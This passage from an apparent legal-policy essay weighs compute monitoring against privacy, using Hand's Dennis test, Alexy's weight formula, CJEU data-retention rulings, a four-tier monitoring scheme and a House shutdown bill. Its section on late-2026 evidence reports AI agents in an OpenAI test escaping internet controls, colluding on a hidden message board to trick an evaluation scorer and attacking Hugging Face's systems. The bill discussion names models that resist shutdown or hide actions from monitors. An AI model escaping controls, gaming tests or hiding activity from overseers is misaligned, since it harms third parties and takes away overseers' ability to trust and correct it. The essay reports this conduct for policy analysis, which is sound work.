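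Technical proofs could eventually remove much of this conflict. A chip or a cryptographic procedure would confirm a single fact, such as that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP or that the developer carried out a required test, and reveal nothing else. Once such proofs were reliable, a government could no longer justify demanding records to check a fact that a proof could confirm. It would still need people to judge whether a model was dangerous in ways that nobody had reduced to a calculation. In 2026 the technology is not ready. Confidential computing is on sale, but Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that using it to prove detailed facts about a workload needed further development, and Rahman and Tajdari still treat tamper-proof monitoring chips as something engineers have yet to build. Ansari cites an estimate that enough such chips would be in use only in the 2030s. A court could hardly strike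 down a rule today because a proof might eventually replace it.

### Does the test always favour weak measures?

Some judges worry that the test leaves governments too little room, because one can always imagine a less intrusive measure. In the Turkish burial case, Judge Lemmens objected that the Court's formula, read literally, makes only the mildest option lawful. According to Lavrysen, Lemmens would treat the failure to choose a milder measure as one factor among several, but he agreed that the authorities should at least have considered alternatives before taking such an extreme step.

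The requirement that an alternative be similarly effective answers much of this objection. "Better cooperation with industry" counts as an alternative to provider reports only once someone explains who would report what, and why dishonest developers would take part. The parents in the burial case, by contrast, had named a specific city. In 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone but, Lu recounts, eventually got into the phone by other means. Both were real alternatives of the kind a court can reasonably expect officials to look for.

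The objection is stronger where nobody knows how well the competing measures work, as is often true of compute monitoring. If the state bears the burden of proof and cannot show that provider reports catch more than developer reports, it must use developer reports, the milder measure. This is sensible when the government can try that measure first and correct a mistake, but harder to accept when one missed project could kill a great many people.

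A government can also bias the test towards strong measures by how it words its aim. If the aim is to know about most training runs above 10^26 FLOP, audited developer reports are a serious alternative to the other measures in the table. But if the aim is to ensure that no dangerous AI project escapes notice, the government can reject every mild measure as inadequate. A court can counter this by holding the government's preferred measure to the same standard. For example, officials who prefer provider reports cannot dismiss developer reports merely for missing some projects, because provider reports miss developers who own their chips.

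## Weighing privacy against uncertain catastrophe

The mildest measure that works can still fail the proportionality test if it does more harm than good. This is unusually hard to judge with AI because a catastrophe could kill millions of people, estimates of its probability differ enormously, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. Judges and scholars have developed three ways to decide under this uncertainty. One multiplies the harm by its probability, another guards against the worst case, and a third requires better evidence for more intrusive measures.

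### Expected harm

In 1949 a New York jury convicted leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. At the time, American courts protected political speech unless it created a "clear and present danger", and no revolution was imminent. In *United States v. Dennis*, Hand (1950) upheld the convictions by restating the test. A court must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the interference with speech needed to avoid the danger.

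Judge Learned Hand deliberately wrote "improbability" where others had considered how far off a danger was. He reasoned that if two dangers are equally probable, it is irrational to prevent the near one and tolerate the later one. Delay matters only because something, such as public debate, may intervene, and because forecasts are less reliable over longer periods. This reasoning suits AI, where the worst dangers may be some years away.

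For a monitoring law, the calculation also has to include how much the law helps:

expected benefit = harm × probability of the harm × share of cases the law prevents

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and monitoring would prevent one in ten such catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade is 1%, monitoring saves 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10,000 lives on average. With a 10% chance, the average rises to 100,000, and with a 0.01% chance, it falls to 100.

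Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nobody has good grounds for choosing among such numbers. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no comparable record or precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

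Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that one can break the question into steps that do have precedents. Researchers would have to build AI that surpasses people, and the AI would have to pursue goals that conflict with ours and displace us as people have displaced other species. Multiplying the probabilities of these three steps gives an estimate. This is a reasonable way to organise one's thinking, but it doesn't narrow the range much. If informed people put each step anywhere between 10% and 90%, the product lies between 0.1% and 73%.

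Another problem with Hand's formula, described in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, is that even a small probability can justify suppression if the harm is grave enough. Human extinction would kill 8 billion people. If its probability is one in a million and monitoring would prevent one case in ten, the expected benefit is still 800 lives. Also counting all the people who would never be born makes the benefit practically unlimited, and no intrusion could outweigh it.

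*Dennis* also shows what a court may base its estimate of probability on. Hand inferred the danger largely from world events, such as the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Prosecutors had not charged the leaders with any overt act to overthrow the government, as Justice Black pointed out in his Supreme Court dissent in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). The Court nevertheless upheld the convictions, and a plurality adopted Hand's test. Justice William Douglas later complained that the threats in such cases were "often loud but always puny". Since 1969 the Court has let governments punish advocacy of lawlessness only if the lawlessness is intended, imminent and likely. That rule does not govern compute monitoring, which does not punish speech, but *Dennis* is still a reason to be wary of probabilities that officials estimate in a time of fear.

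### Precaution

Officials who distrust all the probability estimates can look at the worst case instead. In its strongest form, the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects this version, arguing that it forbids both regulation and inaction because each carries risks.

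Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends precautions where the worst case is a catastrophe. People often give too little weight to a small chance of an enormous loss, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Sunstein also distinguishes risk, where one can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where one cannot.

Sunstein returns to the subject, with AI as an example, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. The article examines the maximin rule, under which one compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should probably take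 the second. Gardiner, who follows John Rawls, limits the rule to cases where:

- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- the chooser cares little about the gains given up;
- the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the threat of it is credible.

Tokson thinks AI is a prime example of such a case, and supported the failed California bill SB 1047 for that reason. Sunstein is more cautious about applying the rule, because a society that eliminated every worst case of AI would lose large gains in health and wealth, and one that spent everything on the first uncertain catastrophe would have nothing left for the next. Earlier writers applied the rule to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but Sunstein thinks those examples now look badly out of date. Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to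 wait and learn.

The condition about gains is useful for compute monitoring because it distinguishes measures by how much society gives up. Society gives up very little when a few dozen developers send a notice about their training runs. It would give up much more if hospitals, newspapers and banks could no longer keep their computing private.

Surveillance also has a worst case. A government that can see who trains which models could use the records to find and stop its opponents' projects. If it also controlled the most capable AI, it might become almost impossible to remove. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, fear that measures against each new technology will add up to a permanent expansion of state power. They recall that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped the FBI expand its surveillance.

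Applied strictly, maximin even counts against monitoring. Monitoring may make an AI catastrophe less likely, but it cannot rule one out. The worst case with monitoring is therefore a catastrophe that happens anyway, perhaps under a repressive government, which is at least as bad as the worst case without monitoring. To defend monitoring, an official has to argue that it reduces the chance of catastrophe enough to justify any added chance of repression, and that argument again depends on at least rough probabilities.

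### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy developed a method that doesn't require exact probabilities but still accounts for the quality of the evidence. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) starts from the practice of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which often rates interferences with rights as light, moderate or serious. The Court considered compulsory health warnings on cigarettes a light interference with tobacco companies' freedom to do business. Because smoking is a serious danger to health, the Court found the warnings obviously justified.

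Alexy derives two rules from such cases. The more a measure harms one right or interest, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. And the more heavily an interference weighs, the more certain its factual premises must be. The weight formula combines them:

relative weight of the right = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the right and the bottom line describes the interest on the other side.

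- *I* is seriousness: 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. For the right, this is the seriousness of the interference. For the other side, it is the seriousness of the harm that would follow if the state dropped the measure.
- *W* is the importance of the right or interest in general, apart from the case. If both sides are equally important, it cancels out.
- *R* is the reliability of the factual premises: 1 if they are firm, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false, which amounts to weak evidence.

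If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure is proportionate. A result of exactly 1 is a tie.

Alexy applies the formula to the German ban on cannabis. The ban certainly interfered with liberty, so the reliability of that claim scores 1. The Court accepted only that the legislature's belief in the need for a ban was "maintainable", which scores 1/2. Even if the danger to public health was serious, which scores 4, the case for the ban weighed no more than 4 × 1/2 = 2. Since the Court upheld the ban, it must have regarded the interference as moderate at most.

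The table applies the same arithmetic to compute monitoring, assuming that the interference is certain, that both sides are equally important in general, and that the catastrophe would be serious, with a score of 4. It uses the earlier ratings of light for a developer's own report, moderate for a provider's usage records, and serious for content inspection.

| Evidence | Weight of the danger | Light measure (1) | Moderate measure (2) | Serious measure (4) |
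|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (1/4) | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1: tie | 2 ÷ 1 = 2: fails | 4 ÷ 1 = 4: fails |
| Plausible (1/2) | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 1 ÷ 2 = 1/2: passes | 2 ÷ 2 = 1: tie | 4 ÷ 2 = 2: fails |
| Firm (1) | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1 ÷ 4 = 1/4: passes | 2 ÷ 4 = 1/2: passes | 4 ÷ 4 = 1: tie |

Weak evidence thus balances only a light measure, plausible evidence a moderate one, and firm evidence a serious one. Each of these is a tie, so the result depends on who wins ties. Alexy holds that a tie leaves the choice to the legislature. Borowski notes in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that the usual definition of proportionality gives the government the benefit of the doubt, but that the formula's structure does not settle who should get it.

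In European human rights law the state has to justify an interference, so a court might rule against the state when the two sides weigh equally. Weak evidence would then support none of these measures, plausible evidence would support only light ones, and no serious measure could ever pass. That last result is too strict. Germany's Constitutional Court, for example, upheld an order that a satirical magazine pay damages for calling a paraplegic army officer a "cripple", although it rated both the insult and the order as serious. A middle course would let the legislature decide ties between lesser interests but would require particularly strong safeguards where both sides are serious.

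The formula can also account for the danger of repression. When more than one right is at stake, Alexy's extended version adds their weights. Suppose a reporting duty interferes lightly with privacy, and weak evidence suggests that a future government would use the reports to destroy political freedom, a serious harm. The total weight against the duty is then 1 + (4 × 1/4) = 2. Weak evidence of an AI catastrophe no longer balances it, though plausible evidence does. A law that reliably prevents such abuse would bring the total back towards 1.

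### Extinction on a scale that ends at 4

One objection is that a scale with a maximum of 4 gives human extinction the same score as an attack that kills a few thousand people. Alexy also offers a nine-step scale, which doubles from 1 for a trivial matter to 256 for the gravest. If extinction scores 256, multiplying by 1/4 for weak evidence still gives 64. That is the lowest grade of serious interference on this scale, so even weak evidence could justify reading some customers' code.

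The change comes entirely from refining only one of the two scales. If reliability also had nine steps, from 1 down to 1/256, the weakest evidence of extinction would score 256 ÷ 256 = 1 and balance only a trivial interference. An analyst can therefore get almost any result by choosing how finely to grade each factor. In a related criticism, *From constitutional discretion to the positivist weight formula* and *Una vez más* accept Alexy's two rules but argue that the equation expresses them badly.

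A more restrained adjustment is to treat life as more important in general than privacy. If life scores 4 and privacy 2, a moderate measure on weak evidence, which previously failed, now ties at (2 × 2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 1. This moves the result one step in the government's favor, but a serious measure on weak evidence still fails.

The low maximum can also be defended. Officials can always describe a larger disaster, but with a maximum of 4 they can strengthen their case only with better evidence, which is harder to produce. This avoids the main problem with Hand's formula. The drawback is that a society that never gives extra weight to extinction will sometimes do too little about it.

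The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects more generally that there are no rational standards for such weighing. Alexy replies that judges give reasons for their ratings, which others can examine and dispute. The numbers only illustrate those judgements. Janjeva and colleagues suggest that British agencies answer structured questions instead of assigning scores, for instance about the data involved and whether people inspect the results. One of their interviewees called the law "an art not a science". For AI, the formula is useful mainly because a government applying it must state how good its evidence is.

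### The evidence in late 2026

The strongest evidence concerns loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) on hacking exercises called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got past the controls on their internet access from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and two independent research groups published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

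The two groups were METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Yet the investigators found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

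Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the investigation for METR, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones (Defense One, 2026). In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot and perhaps the last. METR's (2026) investigation looked mostly at one week in July and left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts and, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, about $400,000 worth of credits for using its models.

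This is firm evidence that AI agents can escape a leading laboratory's controls, cooperate and attack another company. It is weaker evidence that they could cause mass deaths, because the agents were trying to pass a test and the known damage was to computer systems. But an agent with a more harmful goal could do worse, so the risk of mass deaths is plausible.

The evidence on people using AI to hack is similar. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, which put it about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. This is firm evidence of a dangerous skill and plausible evidence that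 someone could use it to cause a catastrophe.

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching its risk threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In November, the company judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

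By contrast, the best experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), found that help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. It was a randomised trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory. This is good evidence against the claim that those models could turn beginners into competent biologists. It is weaker evidence about the stronger models of late 2026 or about people who already have training. A careful court would probably call the biological danger plausible.

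Expert estimates add little precision. Tokson cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate above 10% within a decade but considered current models low-risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures have no foundation. Because informed people disagree this much, their estimates cannot make the evidence firm. The estimates do suggest that the claim of danger is not evidently false, which is enough for a value of 1/4 on Alexy's scale.

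### The case against restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictive policies even if the danger is plausible. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also think attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands can increase the danger. If many products rely on the same model, one flaw exposes them all. And if society relies on keeping a capability secret, a single leak or a cheaper training method leaves it unprepared.

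They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Laboratories that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, hospitals can get help fixing their software, and companies can pay researchers who report flaws. These defences work whether or not an attacker used AI, and remain useful even if forecasts of AI progress are wrong.

Tokson answers that the principle about reasonable disagreement would invalidate a large part of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change and pandemics, for example, without knowing exact probabilities. This is a strong reply to the principle in its general form, but it doesn't address the practical argument for resilience. If other defences would prevent most of the harm, dropping compute monitoring would do less harm, and the government's interest in monitoring should score lower.

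Their 2026 essay allows a more precise comparison between measures. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary, and demand a stronger justification for it, the more of these features it has:

1. It restricts activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through emergency powers.

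The 2024 US draft rule for cloud providers used emergency powers to make them report on customers who might one day cause harm. A statute that required laboratories to report on their own models would avoid the use of emergency powers and much of the reporting on customers. Since the attack on Hugging Face, a duty to report escaped agents would also rest on a past incident, not only on expected harm.

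Narayanan and Kapoor support several measures of this kind, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They therefore disagree with supporters of compute governance most sharply over licences, restrictions on releasing models and the surveillance of data centres, and much less over developers' own reports.

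### Evidence for the remedy

Evidence that AI is dangerous does not show that monitoring compute would make it safer. Alexy's formula reflects this distinction. In the cannabis case, reliability referred to the premise that a ban was necessary to avoid the danger, not just the premise that cannabis was harmful. Even Hand allowed only as much interference as was necessary to avoid the danger.

The case for compute monitoring therefore needs two premises and is no more reliable than the weaker one. The grades below are judgements, and each danger is rated grave (4).

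| Danger | Evidence of a grave danger | Evidence that training-run reports or usage records would reduce it | Weight of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from a well-known laboratory | Plausible | Weak | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| Someone misuses a finished model | Plausible | Weak | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| A developer secretly trains a dangerous model | Weak | Plausible | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |

In each case the score balances only a light measure, such as a developer's own report. The third row is the most open to dispute. Experiments suggest that technical signals can reveal many hidden training runs, but nobody has publicly documented a hidden run that produced a catastrophically dangerous model. Treating that danger as plausible would give a score of 4 × 1/2 = 2, enough to balance a moderate measure such as a know-your-customer rule. Multiplying the reliability of the two premises instead of taking the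 lower one would give smaller scores throughout.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why the first row scores so low. Everyone knew that OpenAI trained large models, so a training-run report would have told officials little about who was responsible. Records of chip-hours would probably have shown a laboratory running many tests, which is normal, but they would not have revealed the agents' message board or what they were discussing on it. OpenAI itself noticed suspicious internal activity only on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion ended. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that Hugging Face detected the attack through its own monitoring, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on defences at the point of attack.

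A report on the model could still have helped indirectly. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. An authority that knew about the training run could have asked how OpenAI supervised its agents, and someone might then have looked. This is a reasonable argument for a light reporting duty, but it depends on officials who ask good questions and a laboratory that can answer them.

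The investigators learned what had happened by reading about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning. Legally, this is content inspection, usually the most serious kind of monitoring. But the transcripts were mostly records of a company's own tests, so reading them exposed far less of anyone's private life than reading a hospital's or newspaper's files would. A court could reasonably consider compulsory access to such transcripts a moderate intrusion if investigators removed any personal data the agents had taken from their victims.

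## Monitoring that tightens and loosens with the evidence

Evidence on AI danger will change, so a monitoring law that suits the evidence in December 2026 may soon be too weak or too intrusive. One answer is for the law to specify what evidence permits each measure and what evidence ends it. Legislators can then set the limits before an emergency, and companies can foresee what would expose them to closer monitoring.

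### The scale in *La Quadrature du Net*

The closest legal model comes from a dispute over French and Belgian rules on keeping connection data. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, was among the claimants. In October 2020, the CJEU weighed the seriousness of each interference against the importance of its aim, and arrived at a graduated set of powers:

| What the state can show | What it may order | Limits |
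|---|---|---|
| It is fighting crime of any kind | Providers keep every user's name and contact details | No time limit required |
| It is fighting serious crime or a serious threat to public security | Providers keep the IP addresses from which everyone connects, and the traffic and location data of groups or places chosen on objective evidence | Only as long as strictly necessary |
| Someone has committed a particular serious crime or attack, or may reasonably be suspected of it | Providers freeze data they already hold that could shed light on it | A set period, with court review |
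| It has valid reason to suspect a person of involvement in terrorism | Providers collect that person's data in real time | A court or independent body reviews the order first, or soon afterwards if it is urgent |
| It faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Providers keep everyone's traffic and location data and scan it automatically | A limited, renewable period, with binding independent review |

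The conditions in the last row are strict. The state needs "sufficiently solid grounds" for believing the threat exists, and the threat must differ in nature and gravity from the general risk of disturbances, even serious ones. The state may renew an order if the threat continues, but retention must not become systematic. The data also stay with the providers. In a companion case about British rules, summarised in the CJEU's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), the Court ruled out transferring such data wholesale to intelligence agencies, even for national security.

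The Court was applying a directive on electronic communications, so it might not treat rented chips the same way. By analogy, a forecast that AI may cause a catastrophe within a decade resembles a general risk. A stolen model that can attack power grids, running on rented chips that nobody has located, is much closer to a present threat. The word "foreseeable" leaves a government some room to argue about cases in between.

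The Court considered automated scanning of everyone's data a particularly serious interference, regardless of how the results are used. It required the search criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. Software that classifies every cloud customer's workload would raise a similar concern, though power-draw readings reveal less about a person than traffic data do.

### The 2024 judgment

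In April 2024 the Court loosened the rule on IP addresses. The case concerned France's online copyright authority, long known as Hadopi, which acts against people whose internet connections are used to share pirated works. Rightholders' organisations collect the IP addresses, and the authority asks internet providers to identify the subscribers behind them. In 2020 the Court had considered general retention of these addresses a serious interference, which ordinary copyright infringement could hardly justify.

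The CJEU (2024) nevertheless accepted such a system under certain conditions. Providers must keep names, IP addresses and traffic data in "genuinely watertight separation", so that nobody can combine them into a profile. Officials may use an address only to identify a suspect. If someone reoffends, officials need approval from a court or independent body before linking the person's name to the titles of the works. An outside body must also check the system regularly.

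La Quadrature du Net, in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), called this a "major U-turn", while eucrim's *Spotlight ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes it as a partial departure from the strict approach. According to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI*, the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had been ready to adapt the case law to suit states that had refused to apply it for over a decade. If so, defining the steps in advance offers less protection than it seems, because a court can later reclassify a measure as less serious and so require less evidence for it.

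The 2024 judgment makes a list of verified compute customers easier to defend if providers keep it separate from usage logs. The judgment helps much less with provider reports on training runs. The copyright authority already knew of an infringement and wanted a name, but a compute authority wants to know which customers are running large jobs, so it has to combine the customer list with the usage logs.

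### An illustrative scheme with four tiers

The scheme below is only an illustration. No legislature has adopted it, and a real statute would have to justify its numbers.

| Tier and measure | Evidence that opens it | Who certifies the evidence | How long it lasts | What returns it to the tier below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *Notice.* Developers report each run above 10^26 FLOP, with its size and dates | Plausible evidence that some of the largest models could be dangerous | The legislature, when it passes the law | Until the law's next review | Two reviews in a row find that the notices led to no useful action, and the duty ends |
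| 2. *Testing.* One developer hands over its test results and gives outside evaluators full access to question the model | An independent evaluator finds a listed dangerous capability, or the developer refuses a short screening test | A public technical body that did not carry out the test | 6 months, renewable after a new test | The model's safeguards withstand a new test, or outside defences have made the capability much less harmful |
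| 3. *Investigation.* Investigators read the logs and transcripts of an incident. If the evidence concerns hidden training, cloud providers report the largest customers in a defined class | A serious incident, or concrete evidence of hidden runs | A judge, using at least one source outside the laboratory | 90 days, renewable on new evidence | The developer fixes the cause, or a full period reveals no hidden run |
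| 4. *Emergency.* All cloud providers freeze their existing usage records and search them for a specified pattern | Firm evidence of a serious, present or foreseeable threat to national security, such as a stolen model with a listed capability running at an unknown site | A court, within 48 hours of the order if there is no time beforehand | 30 days, renewable on new evidence | The authority finds and stops the model, or the court no longer considers the threat present |

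The tiers roughly follow the earlier weighing, in which more intrusive measures need more reliable evidence. Tiers 2 and 3 normally apply to one developer, so a dangerous finding at one laboratory doesn't subject the others to closer monitoring. When a tier ends, the authority and the providers delete what they collected or froze under it, unless a court needs the records as evidence.

In the Hugging Face attack, tier 3 could have opened for OpenAI when it disclosed the breach on 21 July 2026. Investigators could then have demanded the transcripts that OpenAI supplied voluntarily. METR and Redwood Research published their findings 36 days later, before the first 90-day period would have ended on 19 October. Tier 4 would have stayed closed, because OpenAI had identified the agents as its own and nobody needed other customers' records to find out who was responsible.

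The conditions for closing a tier are harder to write than those for opening it. A capability remains known after a laboratory discovers it, and nobody can recall model weights once they are public. A tier that closed only when the danger had disappeared might therefore never close, so most of the conditions in the table depend on whether safeguards have improved or whether the measure still achieves anything.

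### The House bill on emergency shutdowns

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. At the rental prices assumed earlier, $100 million buys roughly 5 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and it will buy more as chips become cheaper. The bill applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

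Such a company would have to be able to shut its system down and would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Covered incidents include a system interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, from suspending one user's access to a complete shutdown. The department would then check compliance through audits, technical data or inspections.

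Like the four-tier scheme, the bill connects a power to defined evidence. But the Homeland Security Secretary, who issues the order, also certifies the evidence after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Trump administration would therefore decide when to use the power (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). A company has 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if it isn't answered within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill doesn't set an end date for an order or say what evidence would end it.

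The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the breach began in a test with an unreleased model. The timing may explain this exclusion, since the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. A government lawyer could argue that agents that break out of a test are no longer in it, but the bill should settle this point. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

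### A global pause on training

Al Ramiah and colleagues would act much earlier. Their "Compute Pause Button" would stop any training run above a compute ceiling, regardless of the evidence about that particular model. They reject tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because such tests cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of. They would use broader performance tests only to adjust the ceiling, for example when a new model needs less compute to match an older one's performance.

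Their argument about unknown dangers is a good reason to base tier 1 on compute, but a weaker reason to stop training, because a halt burdens a harmless developer far more than a notice does. Their method of adjustment also mainly tightens the limit. More efficient training gives officials a reason to lower the ceiling, but a fall in danger, perhaps from better safeguards, would not by itself give them a reason to raise it.

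The plan would also need extensive monitoring before any pause, including a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers and checks on where chips are after sale, along with limits built into the hardware. The paper compares the technical controls, tracing and legal rules to the legs of a tripod, which is likely to fall if one is missing. A government could therefore hardly start with the mildest part and add the rest as evidence accumulated.

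### When laboratories produce the evidence

Any scheme that responds to evidence gives laboratories a reason not to look for that evidence. Suppose a laboratory thinks a thorough test has a 30% chance of finding a listed capability, and that six months in tier 2 would cost it $10 million. Taking the test costs it 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million on average, while avoiding the test costs nothing. If refusing the test also puts the laboratory in tier 2, avoiding it costs $10 million for certain, so taking the test is cheaper, provided that the laboratory cannot choose an easy test.

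A refusal should, however, lead only to tier 2, not to an investigation of the developer's records or customers. Refusing doesn't prove danger, and the state still has to justify what it does.

Outsiders can supply some of the evidence, as Hugging Face did in July. A month earlier, Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But outsiders usually learn about a model after its release or after an accident. For unreleased models, the authority would depend heavily on whistleblowers and evaluators with access.

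### Why tiers rise faster than they fall

Officials may be blamed for an attack if they close a tier too early, but hardly anyone notices an unnecessary renewal. France shows how a temporary power can persist. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the existing threat justified general retention of connection data (*Données de connexion*, 2021). A bill that the Conseil d'État reviewed that year let the prime minister order retention by decree for up to a year at a time. The government did so in October 2021 and again in October 2022, citing a "grave and current" threat both times. In *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, Rojszczak criticises the French court for distorting the European judgment.

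The rule for closing a tier can matter as much as the rule for opening it. Suppose an incident opens an emergency tier with a probability of 10% in any year when it is closed, and officials close an open tier with probability *q* each year. Over a long period, the tier is open for this share of the time:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + *q*)

If *q* is 50%, the tier is open about 17% of the time. If officials are more cautious and *q* is only 10%, the tier is open half the time, even though incidents are no more frequent. The scheme therefore makes tiers 3 and 4 close automatically unless the authority brings new evidence. Officials then need some evidence to keep a tier open, though political pressure remains because a frightened court may accept thin evidence.

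Governments do sometimes loosen controls quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, after learning of the Amazon finding, and lifted them later the same month. The harm was obvious because customers had lost access to a product they used. Customers are unlikely to press for an end to monitoring they don't notice, such as an agency quietly reading their usage records.

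### Building the system before the emergency

The June controls also show why some preparation has to come first. They applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Far fewer people would have been affected if an identity system had already been in place, but that system would have collected personal information about customers long before the government had a reason to restrict anyone.

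O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, argues that compulsory shutdown mechanisms would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s US government plan for encryption hardware that officials would have had a key to. The comparison is strongest for switches that someone outside the company could operate, because an attacker could use them too. The House bill's approach is less risky because it requires the company itself to keep the ability to stop its system. The bill also directs the Secretary to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure.

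A government can prepare without collecting new data by agreeing on a standard format for usage records, training judges and rehearsing an emergency with invented customers. The power to freeze existing data is a useful model because it doesn't require providers to stockpile records in advance. If a provider normally keeps billing records for a year, a freeze on the last day of a nine-month training run would still preserve those for the whole run. The authority would lose older records, but that loss is small compared with the benefit of not keeping everyone's data indefinitely.

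Chips with built-in monitoring are harder to reconcile with this approach. Engineers cannot install them during an emergency, and if a government waits for firm evidence, the chips may arrive years too late. If it installs them now, every later government inherits the ability to watch or stop large computations, and only the law prevents those governments from using it without the required evidence. A proportionality assessment should therefore count the risk of abuse at the time the government decides to build the system, even if the monitoring is switched off.

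## Minimum safeguards from the European Court of Human Rights

Once a government can monitor compute, the main protection against misuse is the law governing that monitoring. Since 1978, the European Court of Human Rights has been working out what a law on secret surveillance must contain. Its first cases concerned opened letters and wiretaps, and two judgments in 2021 concerned agencies that copy internet traffic in bulk.

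### From *Klass* to *Zakharov*

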